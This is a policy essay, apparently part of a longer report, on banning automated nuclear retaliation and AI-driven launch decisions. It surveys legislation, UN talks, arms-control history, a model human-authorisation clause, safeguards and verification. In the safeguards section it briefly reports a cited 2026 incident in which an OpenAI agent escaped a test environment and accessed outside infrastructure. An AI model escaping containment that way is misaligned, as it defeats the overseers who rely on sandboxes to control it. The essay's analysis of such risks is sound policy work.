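A ban on AI in targeting would have a drawback. Vaddi thinks AI could help a president in a nuclear war by identifying targets that other weapons had already destroyed, and that such efficiencies might eventually allow a smaller arsenal. However, a president with a few minutes to decide may have little choice but to accept the targets the software selects.

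The proposal that went furthest came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee. According to PolicyRisk's *S4707*, their bill would forbid letting AI or autonomous systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, except where another law permitted it. The exception changes little, since Congress could override the ban with a later law anyway.

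The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority included much of the Coons-Reed text in its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027. Liang writes that the draft would categorically prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting. The committee lists "prohibited uses" of autonomous weapons and AI among the rules its bill would write into law.

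The table applies these wordings to three possible arrangements. The entries are interpretations, since no court has ruled on any of the texts.

| Wording | Software alone judges a warning; the president decides | Software selects the targets; the president decides | A machine launches under a rule the president approved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement | Allowed | Allowed | Open to argument |
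| Joint paper of 2022 | Ruled out | Ruled out unless people check the targets | Ruled out |
| Section 1638 | Allowed if safeguards stay intact | Allowed if safeguards stay intact | Against stated policy |
| Slotkin's bill | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if the machine uses AI |
| Gillibrand's bill | Allowed, perhaps only after approval | Banned | Banned if the machine uses AI |
| Senate committee's draft | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, unless the earlier approval counts as the decision |

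The condition "if the machine uses AI" could matter because an old-fashioned trigger made of sensors and relays might not meet the legal definition of artificial intelligence. The committee's draft is better on this point because it also covers autonomy. The international pledges avoid the problem by requiring human control whatever the technology.

The draft would also preserve some of the time pressure that makes automation attractive. The contents list of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a "prohibition on reduction of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A president might feel pressed to launch these silo-based missiles before enemy warheads arrive.

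The committee's ban was not law by 8 December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the defence act on 22 July. Liang describes the version that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June as sparser and more deferential to the Pentagon. That version would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on its bill and the House's. The launch ban can take effect only if the compromise includes it, both chambers pass that text and the president signs it.

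### The United Nations

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called for a binding international agreement that people, not machines, must control any use of nuclear weapons. Russell (2025), in *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, reports that he was presenting guidelines from an international commission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same session that the United States totally rejected attempts to govern AI globally. He argued that overregulation and a fixation on social equity would stifle the technology.

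Kratsios was objecting to international control of AI in general. The United States had already promised human control over nuclear use, so its dispute with the Netherlands was about whether to make such a promise binding. The General Assembly later adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but as a recommendation it imposed no legal duty on the nuclear states.

Talks on autonomous weapons in general have gone on longer. About five in six UN members support a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

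Before the convention's conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

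Even a strong accord in Geneva might do little about nuclear retaliation, because the convention deals with conventional weapons and the talks concern lethal systems such as armed drones. Countries would have to agree to apply a conventional-weapons treaty to their nuclear forces, even though an automatic nuclear launcher could fit a broad definition of an autonomous weapon. The two largest nuclear powers have resisted binding rules even for drones. The accord would more naturally cover automatic counter-attacks with conventional weapons, such as a drone that strikes back at a radar or missile site.

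## Should automated retaliation be regulated now?

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). They adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The participants also want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, but they did not define "reckless integration".

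No government is publicly known to run a fully automatic nuclear launcher, so a ban now would mainly restrain governments that don't yet want such a launcher. Supporters think this is the best time to act, while some critics think it makes a ban pointless.

### The case for acting now

It would be unwise to wait for a failure before regulating automated nuclear retaliation, because a mistaken launch could do irreparable harm. Regulators usually learn from accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz mention Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Authorities then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software. After a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to make such corrections.

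However, a ban could also do irreversible harm. Lowther and McGiffin believe automation could deter a nuclear attack, and if they are right, banning it might lead to a nuclear war. But a government can reverse a ban more easily than a launch. For example, the 1971 treaty on seabed weapons lets a party leave on three months' notice. Better data could help estimate the likelihood of each disaster, but how much risk a state may impose on neutral countries for the sake of its own deterrent is a question of values.

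Automated retaliation is also easier to give up before anyone depends on it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue for restraint before a technology becomes part of military forces, because restraint is harder once nuclear planners have adopted the technology. By then officers have trained with the system, and the state may have neglected the reserve command posts it would need if it gave the system up.

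The value of acting early depends on how likely states are to automate. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 1 per cent chance each year of installing an automatic launcher, independently of the others. The chance that none has done so after ten years is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so diplomats who waited would probably have to persuade someone to dismantle a working system. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance that none has done so is about 91 per cent, and waiting would probably do little harm. Much of the disagreement about timing stems from different estimates of this yearly chance, which nobody can measure.

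If Khalin is right that Russia's modernised bunker can work automatically, a ban would require Russia to disable that mode or promise never to use it. Soviet leaders apparently chose not to use such a mode in the 1980s, so Russia might still find that promise acceptable.

A third argument is that most nuclear-armed states have already made overlapping pledges. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, describes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A year later the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, according to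 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

But similar pledges have not yet led to a common text. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference of the 75 parties. All five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had endorsed some form of human control by the time of its 2026 conference. Yet Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft for that conference, which then failed to agree on a final document. This suggests that the main difficulty is getting nuclear-armed states to negotiate at all.

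Agreement may also become harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the outcome of the 2024 summit on responsible military AI. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused. Schwartz and Horowitz write that AI is speeding up conventional war, so a state that fears rapid defeat may become more willing to automate its nuclear forces.

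A crisis can make agreement easier. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. It is hard to predict whether the next crisis would have the same effect, and a government that waits for it might not survive it.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a formal ban would make the consequences of cheating worse, even though compliance would be extremely hard to verify. They suggest that states also announce in advance that they would impose sanctions or other penalties on anyone caught building an automatic launcher. Sanctions might have little effect on Russia or North Korea, which already face many.

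Publicity might be a stronger deterrent. A state that wants to threaten others with an automatic launcher has to announce it, and under a ban it would then be admitting a violation. Even bluffing would have a downside, because the state would be claiming to have broken its word. A ban would therefore be most useful against automated threats like the one in the Estonia scenario, and less useful against a state that built a launcher secretly for its own reassurance.

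### The case for waiting, or against a ban

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) treats measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic. It argues that political leaders, especially autocrats, would never surrender the most important decision of their lives. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to promise human control because neither would have considered anything else.

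This argument has considerable merit, but Vaddi recalls that the United States worked for a couple of years to get that promise, and a military would probably not publish its requests for nuclear launch software. Soviet history is stronger evidence against the article's view. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger, and a senior party official was still pressing for a fully automated system in 1985. A leader who switches on such a system may not see this as giving up control, because he keeps the decision while he is alive, and after his death the machine carries out his orders without relying on officers he may distrust.

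If the article is right, a ban would also have few drawbacks, because no government would give up anything it wanted. The remaining drawbacks would be the time diplomats spent on it and the risk that the public would think the problem was solved. A promise to do what a government already intends can still be useful if those intentions change or a different leader takes over.

Another objection is that a ban would restrain only honest states. Cheating is a serious problem for limits on missile numbers, because a state could gain an advantage by secretly building more. An honest state loses less by giving up its automatic launcher, since that launcher would not stop a cheater's from firing. As Schwartz and Horowitz argue, a force that can survive an attack is better protection, and a ban on automatic launch would leave states free to build one.

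This answer works less well for a state that cannot protect its forces or its leaders. North Korea, for instance, might see a ban as a demand that it leave its leadership more vulnerable to attack. A ban could still allow such a state to build reserve command posts, hide its missiles or authorise officers in advance to retaliate, although a dictator who fears a coup may not want to give officers that power. Judging a ban involves the factual question of how much security he would lose and the moral question of whether his regime's survival justifies a greater risk of accidental nuclear war for everyone else. He and his neighbours are likely to answer the moral question differently.

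Loose wording could also restrict useful tools. Some might read "reckless integration" to include software that flags false alarms, even though such software could make a mistaken launch less likely. Kimball (2026) acknowledges in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle of keeping a human in the loop has no agreed definitions. He also wants to go well beyond banning automatic launch. In his July speech, he suggested keeping AI out of nuclear target selection too, though Vaddi thinks it could be useful there.

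A narrower ban could prohibit machines from ordering a nuclear launch and leave warning software to separate rules, which would avoid most of this problem. It would also weaken the objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which starts from AI's potential to greatly amplify a state's power, because a country that promised not to let software launch nuclear weapons could still use AI in almost every other part of its armed forces. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues in *The Washington Quarterly* that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development.

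AI Frontiers also argues that fear of machines distracts from more likely causes of nuclear war. It would prioritize regulating hypersonic weapons, which it says could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The effect of these weapons on warning time is disputed, as O'Brien's criticism of Lowther and McGiffin showed. But its broader argument is persuasive, because launch on warning already exists and people have misread warning data, whereas no automatic launcher is known to have been switched on.

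The Rome Declaration deals with both problems. Its signatories want states to move away from launch on warning and give leaders more time to decide. A president who has no need to launch quickly also has less reason to automate. A narrow ban on automatic launch would be easier to agree on than limits on hypersonic missiles or launch on warning, because it would mostly leave states' current practices unchanged. The other limits would take away something that some states already have. If diplomats have time for only one negotiation, they would have to choose between automatic launch, a smaller danger they can probably address, and the larger danger from hypersonic missiles and launch on warning, which they may not be able to address.

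### What happened to other weapons?

Supporters of early action often point to weapons that states restricted before using them widely. In the Seabed Treaty of 1971, countries agreed not to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and none is known to have broken it. But the superpowers hardly needed seabed weapons. They already had missile submarines, which the treaty did not restrict and which were harder to destroy than fixed launchers because they could move.

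The ban on blinding lasers came later in the weapon's development. In 1995 a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States had its own laser programmes. That October, states agreed not to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. The agreement has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used purpose-built blinding lasers on a large scale.

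States were less successful at limiting missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These missiles made a first strike more attractive, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. The United States began testing them in 1968. In 1970 it proposed a ban with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had long refused to allow. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that would still have allowed it to carry out the tests it had not yet done. The United States deployed its first such missiles later that year, and the Soviet Union followed by the middle of the decade.

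The two countries finally agreed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left a separate treaty on missile defences. Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser in 1970, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple-warhead missiles more carefully.

UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons have also made limited progress in more than a decade, Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, while such weapons cause casualties in Ukraine every day. The November 2026 conference only extended the talks.

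| Weapon | Stage when states tried to restrict it | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Not deployed | Low, because submarines were better | Treaty of 1971, apparently respected |
| Blinding lasers | In development, with one on sale | Modest, and other lasers stayed legal | Ban of 1995, apparently respected |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | In testing in 1970; widely deployed by 1993 | High | The 1993 treaty never took effect |
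| Autonomous conventional weapons | In development, then in use during the talks | High | No binding rules |
| Automatic nuclear launcher | None known to be switched on | Low for states with secure forces; possibly high for others | Pledges only |

The weapons that states restricted early were also the ones they wanted least, so these cases may not show that acting early helps. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on desirability (a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people find it) and feasibility (the social and political conditions for an agreement). Talks on autonomous weapons started early but still failed, because powerful states wanted the weapons.

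Timing matters even when a weapon's value is disputed. When the superpowers made their offers in 1970, neither had deployed missiles with separately aimed warheads, and a ban on testing might have stopped both from doing so. By 1993 each had thousands of warheads on such missiles, and a dispute over missile defence was enough to defeat the agreement. An early ban may still fail, but it doesn't require states to give up weapons they already have.

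A ban on automatic launchers would resemble the ban on blinding lasers in some ways. It would prohibit one use of a technology and leave the rest legal, and most nuclear-armed states appear to see little value in the prohibited use. Many people would also find the idea of a machine starting a nuclear war horrifying. However, a soldier blinded by a laser is evidence of a violation, whereas an automatic launcher might leave no visible evidence until it fired. The laser ban could also survive a few violations, while a single violation of a ban on automatic launchers could be catastrophic if a false alarm followed.

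The launcher's military value also varies between states much more than the value of these other weapons, such as the seabed missile, did. The United States has little use for automatic launch because it has submarines at sea, while a small nuclear power that expects an attack on its leader may feel it needs the system. The historical cases therefore suggest that the larger powers could reach an agreement, but they give little reason to expect North Korea to join.

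Even hostile states can sometimes agree on limits. Scharre and Lamberth note in a 2022 report from CNAS, an American think tank, that states have refrained from using certain weapons even at the height of total war. But a country fighting for its survival might be more willing to forgo a poison or a type of bullet than a system it thinks protects its leaders.

### Pledge, declaration, law or treaty?

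Blanchard thinks the debate on conventional autonomous weapons has become stuck on a choice between a binding treaty and nothing. Governments also have several options for regulating automated retaliation, which differ mainly in how quickly they could be adopted and how hard they would be to reverse.

A unilateral pledge is the fastest option, because a government can make one without persuading anyone else. But a government can also change its pledge easily, as the United States did in 2026 when it dropped a phrase without a vote in Congress. Kimball calls changeable national policies and executive orders inadequate. Informal restraint does sometimes work, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that create debris as examples. The second example is weaker now, because Russia blew up one of its own satellites in a test in 2021.

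In a joint political declaration, several governments adopt the same text without making it legally binding. Such a declaration would remove the differences between the existing pledges, and a government that withdrew would have to explain itself to the others. But governments can weaken a declaration to attract more signatures. Kimball points out that the American draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included human control over nuclear weapons, and that the published version left it out.

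Domestic law can bind a government more firmly, at least where courts and legislatures are independent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants the law, rather than the Pentagon or technology companies, to set limits on military AI. A law can also cut off money for a launcher before anyone builds it. In a state where the leader controls the legislature, a law is little more than a pledge, and North Korea's law already promises an automatic strike. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore propose an international agreement under which each signatory would also write the ban into its own law.

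A treaty is the hardest option to reverse and gives other states the clearest grounds for complaint if someone breaks it. It is also usually the slowest, because the US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority and relations between the nuclear powers are poor. Nikita Gryazin argues in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that negotiations will take time, and that states should meanwhile exchange information about their rules for human control and set up ways to communicate about AI-related incidents. These practices could later support a treaty.

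Blanchard describes some policymakers who worry that modest steps can close off stronger ones, and others who think modest steps prepare the way for them. Both outcomes are possible here. The nuclear powers could present a vague declaration as proof that they had dealt with the problem. A declaration with one precise sentence against automatic launch would be harder to use this way, because negotiators could later copy the sentence into a treaty.

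The seven states that have already made pledges could begin with such a declaration, which would require less agreement than a treaty and is close to their present policies. A treaty on the same narrow point might not take as long as critics expect, since the United States and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Seabed Treaty in about two years. It also would not need every nuclear-armed state to join at the start. An automatic launcher does not defend against another one, so members would lose little security by giving theirs up while North Korea stayed out.

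## What should a rule say, and could anyone check it?

States broadly agree that people should control nuclear weapons, but they have not defined which actions a person must perform, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A rule would have to be more exact than the existing pledges. The following clause is only an illustration:

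> No nuclear weapon may be launched unless an authorised person, informed of the current situation, takes a positive action to order that launch.

A machine that launches unless someone cancels it would break this clause, because failing to cancel is not a positive action. The words "informed of the current situation" exclude a decision made months earlier, and "that launch" means approving a general rule is not enough. "Authorised" leaves each state free to choose who may give the order, including a successor or a general with advance permission. The clause does not mention artificial intelligence, so it applies to an electrical relay as well as a neural network.

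### Five test cases

The table applies the clause to five arrangements. The last column shows what changes if the clause also requires that the person be free to decide against launching.

| Arrangement | Clause as written | If the person must also be free not to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as Yarynich described it | Permitted if the bunker crew count as informed | Permitted only if the crew may refuse |
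| Fully automatic launcher | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Launch on warning, with options drafted by AI | Permitted, but unclear if software alone judged the warning | No change |
| Letter of last resort | Permitted if the captain has the choice; unclear if the letter orders retaliation | Permission to retaliate is allowed; an order to retaliate is not |
| North Korea's standing order | Unclear; depends on who releases the weapons and what they know | Forbidden if officers have to fire |

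A leader who switches on a fully automatic launcher takes a positive action, but the leader is approving a rule for when to launch, not ordering a particular launch.

The clause allows Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because authorised officers in the bunker order the launch. It is less clear whether those officers are informed. They would know that sensors had detected nuclear explosions and that Moscow was not answering, but perhaps not who had attacked or whether the war was already over. A strict reading of "informed" would forbid retaliation in the situation for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter, while a loose one would allow a launch by a crew that had seen only a red light.

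A president who picks from a menu of AI-drafted options takes a positive action, but may be acting on false information. If President Carter had ordered a launch because of the test scenario in 1979, he would have relied on a completely false official report. The clause can't sensibly require the information to be true, since a leader could not know in advance whether an order complied. It could require the leader to have the information checked in a particular way.

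When the captain opens a letter of last resort, the prime minister who wrote it is dead and cannot know the current situation, so the captain has to be the authorised person. The captain can fill that role if the letter leaves the choice open. If it orders retaliation, the captain is arguably carrying out an order rather than giving one.

North Korea's law is hard to classify because the procedure behind it is secret. An official who confirmed Kim Jong Un's death and then chose to send the launch signal might comply. Crews ordered to fire if headquarters fell silent would launch the missiles themselves, but they would be obeying a decision Kim had made earlier and might know almost nothing about what had happened.

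### Amending the clause

A rule requiring that the person be free to refuse would prohibit using officers as parts of a machine. It would also stop British prime ministers from ordering a captain to retaliate. The rule would be hard to apply to Perimeter, because it is unclear whether its operators are free to refuse.

Defining "informed" would help a rule address AI. The European Leadership Network suggests a minimum standard under which decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The rule could also require that satellite and radar reports reach the decision-maker separately, before any software combines them.

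*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes further and recommends either banning AI advice on nuclear strategy or limiting it with precise technical rules. A ban would forbid the AI-drafted options in the third test case. The paper also favors a standing international standards body over a fixed treaty, because AI keeps changing. However, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. A clause about what a person must do should also stay relevant longer than one about a type of software.

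The most important amendment is to also forbid installing a connection that lets a warning system trigger a launch without a human decision. Under the current wording, a state breaks the clause only when it launches, which is too late for anyone to enforce it. With the amendment, Russia, for instance, would have to remove any automatic mode from its modernised bunker, even one it never intended to use. Drafters would need to define the connection narrowly, because ordinary command networks also carry both warning data and launch orders.

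### Safeguards that would give the clause effect

A promise to keep people in control does little by itself to prevent an unintended launch, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which also calls for risk assessment, safeguards and backups. Torges sorts nuclear safeguards into three groups in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026): those that make sure forces act only on genuine orders, those that limit the damage one compromised part can do, and those that check whether the order itself is sound. Torges expects leaders to accept the first two kinds, which protect their control, and to resist checks on their own orders.

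Under the two-person rule, both officers in an American Minuteman missile crew must agree that an order is valid and turn their keys together. A crew in another launch centre must do the same. This makes it hard for a rogue officer to start a war, but the president who gives the order needs nobody's consent. Requiring a second official to agree would protect against a leader's mistake, but it would also make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing leaders. If two officials each had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that retaliation could be ordered would be 75 per cent if either could order it alone, but only 25 per cent if both had to agree.

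Codes protect weapons from unauthorized use. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. These locks work only if their owners use them properly. Blair claimed that the US Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that the real codes would not be available in a war. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile.

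A valid code also proves only that the sender had it. A computer that stores the code can send an authentic order that no person has approved. To support the clause, a state would have to keep at least part of each code away from any machine that could send it automatically, for instance in a safe that an officer must open.

A technical barrier between analysis and launch would serve the same purpose. Kimball wants AI that assists with early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority. The analysis software could receive sensor data but would have no electronic connection to the weapons, so a person would have to relay its conclusions. The European Leadership Network cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and accessed outside infrastructure. The incident is a reason to rely on physical barriers more than on assurances about how a model will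 behave, though it does not show that AI could break into a nuclear command system.

No barrier can stop bad advice, because the advice has to reach the person. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, again warned that bad advice could be more dangerous than giving AI direct authority over weapons. Independent warning sources are the main protection against it. A rule that satellites and radars must both report missiles directly would have screened out three of the four false alarms compared earlier, and probably the fourth.

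A minimum decision time would give people a chance to use those sources. Suppose a state promised to wait at least 30 minutes after the first warning before launching. Most false alarms would be over by then, but a Russian missile would also have reached the United States, so the state would be giving up launch on warning. It could make the promise harder to break by lowering the alert level of its missiles, for example by storing a necessary part elsewhere. This is easiest for a state with submarines at sea. A state that expects its leaders to die during the wait would also need a reserve command post, and a crew like Perimeter's could provide one without breaking the clause.

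### Fail-safe reviews

A state needs a way to check whether its safeguards work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, urges nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, comprehensive searches for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons. Each state can review its own forces without a treaty or a rival's agreement.

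Only the United States is known to have done this, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025). An independent commission carried out the first review between 1990 and 1992. Little about the review is public, but Berghofer links it to at least one change. In the late 1990s the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

Congress ordered a second review in a 2022 defence law, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. According to NTI, the review covered all US nuclear systems and finished in 2024. No findings are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found a serious fault or whether anyone fixed it. It is also unclear when Congress learned of the findings. NTI reports that Congress received a briefing, while Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not yet had one. NTI is probably better informed, because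 it helped bring about the review.

France discloses more about its safeguards than Britain does. Its Defence Code describes how the state separates the people who keep the weapons secure from those who carry out orders, and the government reports to the French parliament on these arrangements. Berghofer takes this as evidence that a state can explain its safeguards without giving away secrets. Britain has no equivalent document, and she finds only one recent discussion of the subject in the British Parliament.

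AI makes such reviews harder. Past reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that both assumptions may no longer hold. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to test whether someone could corrupt the data and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

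A review might also recommend more automation. The American commission of 1990 had to both protect against unauthorised use and assure "timely, reliable execution when authorised". Reviewers who worried mainly that a president's order might not get through might see an automatic launcher as an improvement. A state that adopted the clause should therefore tell its reviewers to treat human authorisation as a fixed requirement.

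### Why an inspector could miss an automatic launcher

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors or satellites can count. New START, for example, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. An automatic launch system adds nothing to such a count, since it could use the same missiles, silos and radio links as a system under human control and differ only in its software and wiring.

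Inspectors allowed to read a state's launch software would have to understand what it did in every situation, confirm that the launch computer was running it, and make sure that nobody changed it after they left. They would also have to rule out a second, undeclared computer. Each step would take them deeper into the state's most secret equipment. States would probably refuse, as Schwartz and Horowitz expect, and with good reason, because the knowledge that would help an inspector find a forbidden connection could also help a hacker create a false alarm.

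Cryptography could reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let a treaty partner track warheads without seeing sensitive details. A state could do something similar with software by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the program. A matching fingerprint would show that the program was unchanged but not what it did.

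Inspectors would also need to trust their own instruments, which the host country could have tampered with. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this an unsolved problem even for equipment that measures warheads.

Research on verifying AI treaties is more optimistic, but it focuses on AI that needs a lot of computing power, while an automatic launcher could run on one ordinary computer or without any computer. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking rules on AI development could be about as manageable as past nuclear verification. His argument applies especially to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*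 suggests tracking how much computing power each country's military uses.

### What outsiders could still learn

Other methods could give partial evidence, as the table shows.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published declaration | Who may order a launch, and which steps need a person | Practice that differs from the text |
| Exchange on procedures | How officers check an alarm, and whether their accounts stay consistent | Secret orders |
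| Observed exercise | A working procedure in which people authorise the launch | A second route that bypasses them |
| Independent national audit | Forbidden connections and ignored rules | Nothing in principle, but foreigners may never see the results |
| Intelligence | Construction, purchases, tests and insiders' accounts | Which mode leaders would choose in a crisis |

A state could easily fake a declaration, but it would give others a definite claim to check against later evidence. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. The Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War, is one model for exchanges. Its members share military information and give notice of large exercises. Officers who had to answer questions every year would find it harder to keep up a false account than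 a government that published one statement.

Observers at an exercise could watch a crew receive an order, check its codes and turn the keys. They would learn that people can launch the missiles, but they couldn't rule out that a machine can launch them too.

Kimball also calls for independent audits. National auditors with security clearances could inspect the wiring and read the code, so they could check compliance much better than any foreigner. But they might be unable to tell anyone what they found. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), completed in June, examines nuclear command after an attack. The whole report is secret, and its public page offers no redacted version. A government could still publish whether its auditors had confirmed that every launch requires a human decision, though a rival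 would have to trust that statement.

A state can gather intelligence without the other state's cooperation. The Russian procurement documents of 2026, for example, revealed construction at a command bunker, but not whether its equipment would act by itself. The engineers and officers who know whether it would are harder to reach, but a secret is difficult to keep when many people share it for a long time. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that someone revealed a forbidden launcher, the chance of exposure over 20 years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

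All of these methods have trouble with a system that can switch between manual and automatic modes. It could pass every inspection in manual mode, and an operator could change the setting as soon as the inspectors left. A state would have most reason to do so in a crisis, when it would be least likely to let inspectors in. Removing the automatic mode would be safer than promising not to select it, because restoring it would take time and involve more people. How much time would depend on the design, and reconnecting a simple cable might take only hours.

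### Agreements without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules that neither could fully check. Their accidents agreement of September 1971 had no inspectors and no end date. Each country promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Each also promised to notify the other of certain dangerous incidents, and of planned missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction.

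Some parts of the agreement were easier to check than others. American satellites could detect a Soviet missile launch, so a missing notice would be obvious, but nobody in Washington could see whether Soviet locks and codes were improving. Still, each government had its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, so it gained little by breaking the promise to improve them. Similarly, a state that doesn't want an automatic launcher anyway would gain little by breaking the clause on human authorisation.

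A 1994 agreement is closer to the problem of the switch. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check what was stored in the other's guidance computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The change had political value and offered some protection if a missile launched by accident, but it could not delay a deliberate attack for long.

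The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly an unverified ban can fail. It had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. Much of what outsiders know about the programme came from defectors, beginning in 1989. The Soviet leadership wanted the weapons and thought it could hide them, and a state that felt the same about an automatic launcher might also break a ban in secret.

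### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

A simple model shows which states such a rule could influence. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a secret automatic launcher and lose *C* if others exposed it, for instance through sanctions or the loss of allies. If the chance of exposure is *d*, cheating pays only if

*d* < *G* / *C*

If the harm to a state from being exposed, *C*, is 20 times what the launcher is worth to it, a 5 per cent chance of exposure is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If a ruler thinks the launcher is vital to his survival and values it at half of *C*, the chance has to reach 50 per cent. A rule with weak verification can therefore restrain states that are only mildly tempted, but probably not a frightened dictator. Without any rule, *C* might be much smaller, because a state that built a launcher wouldn't be breaking a promise.

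A state may also make a commitment sincerely, but a later leader, or the same leader in a desperate war, may want something different. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They distinguish promises, which give a state more to lose by committing a forbidden act, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the act difficult or impossible. The clause alone is a promise, while physical barriers between warning and launch systems come closer to a guarantee, since a new leader would have to order engineers to rebuild the connection, and some of them might object or reveal the order.

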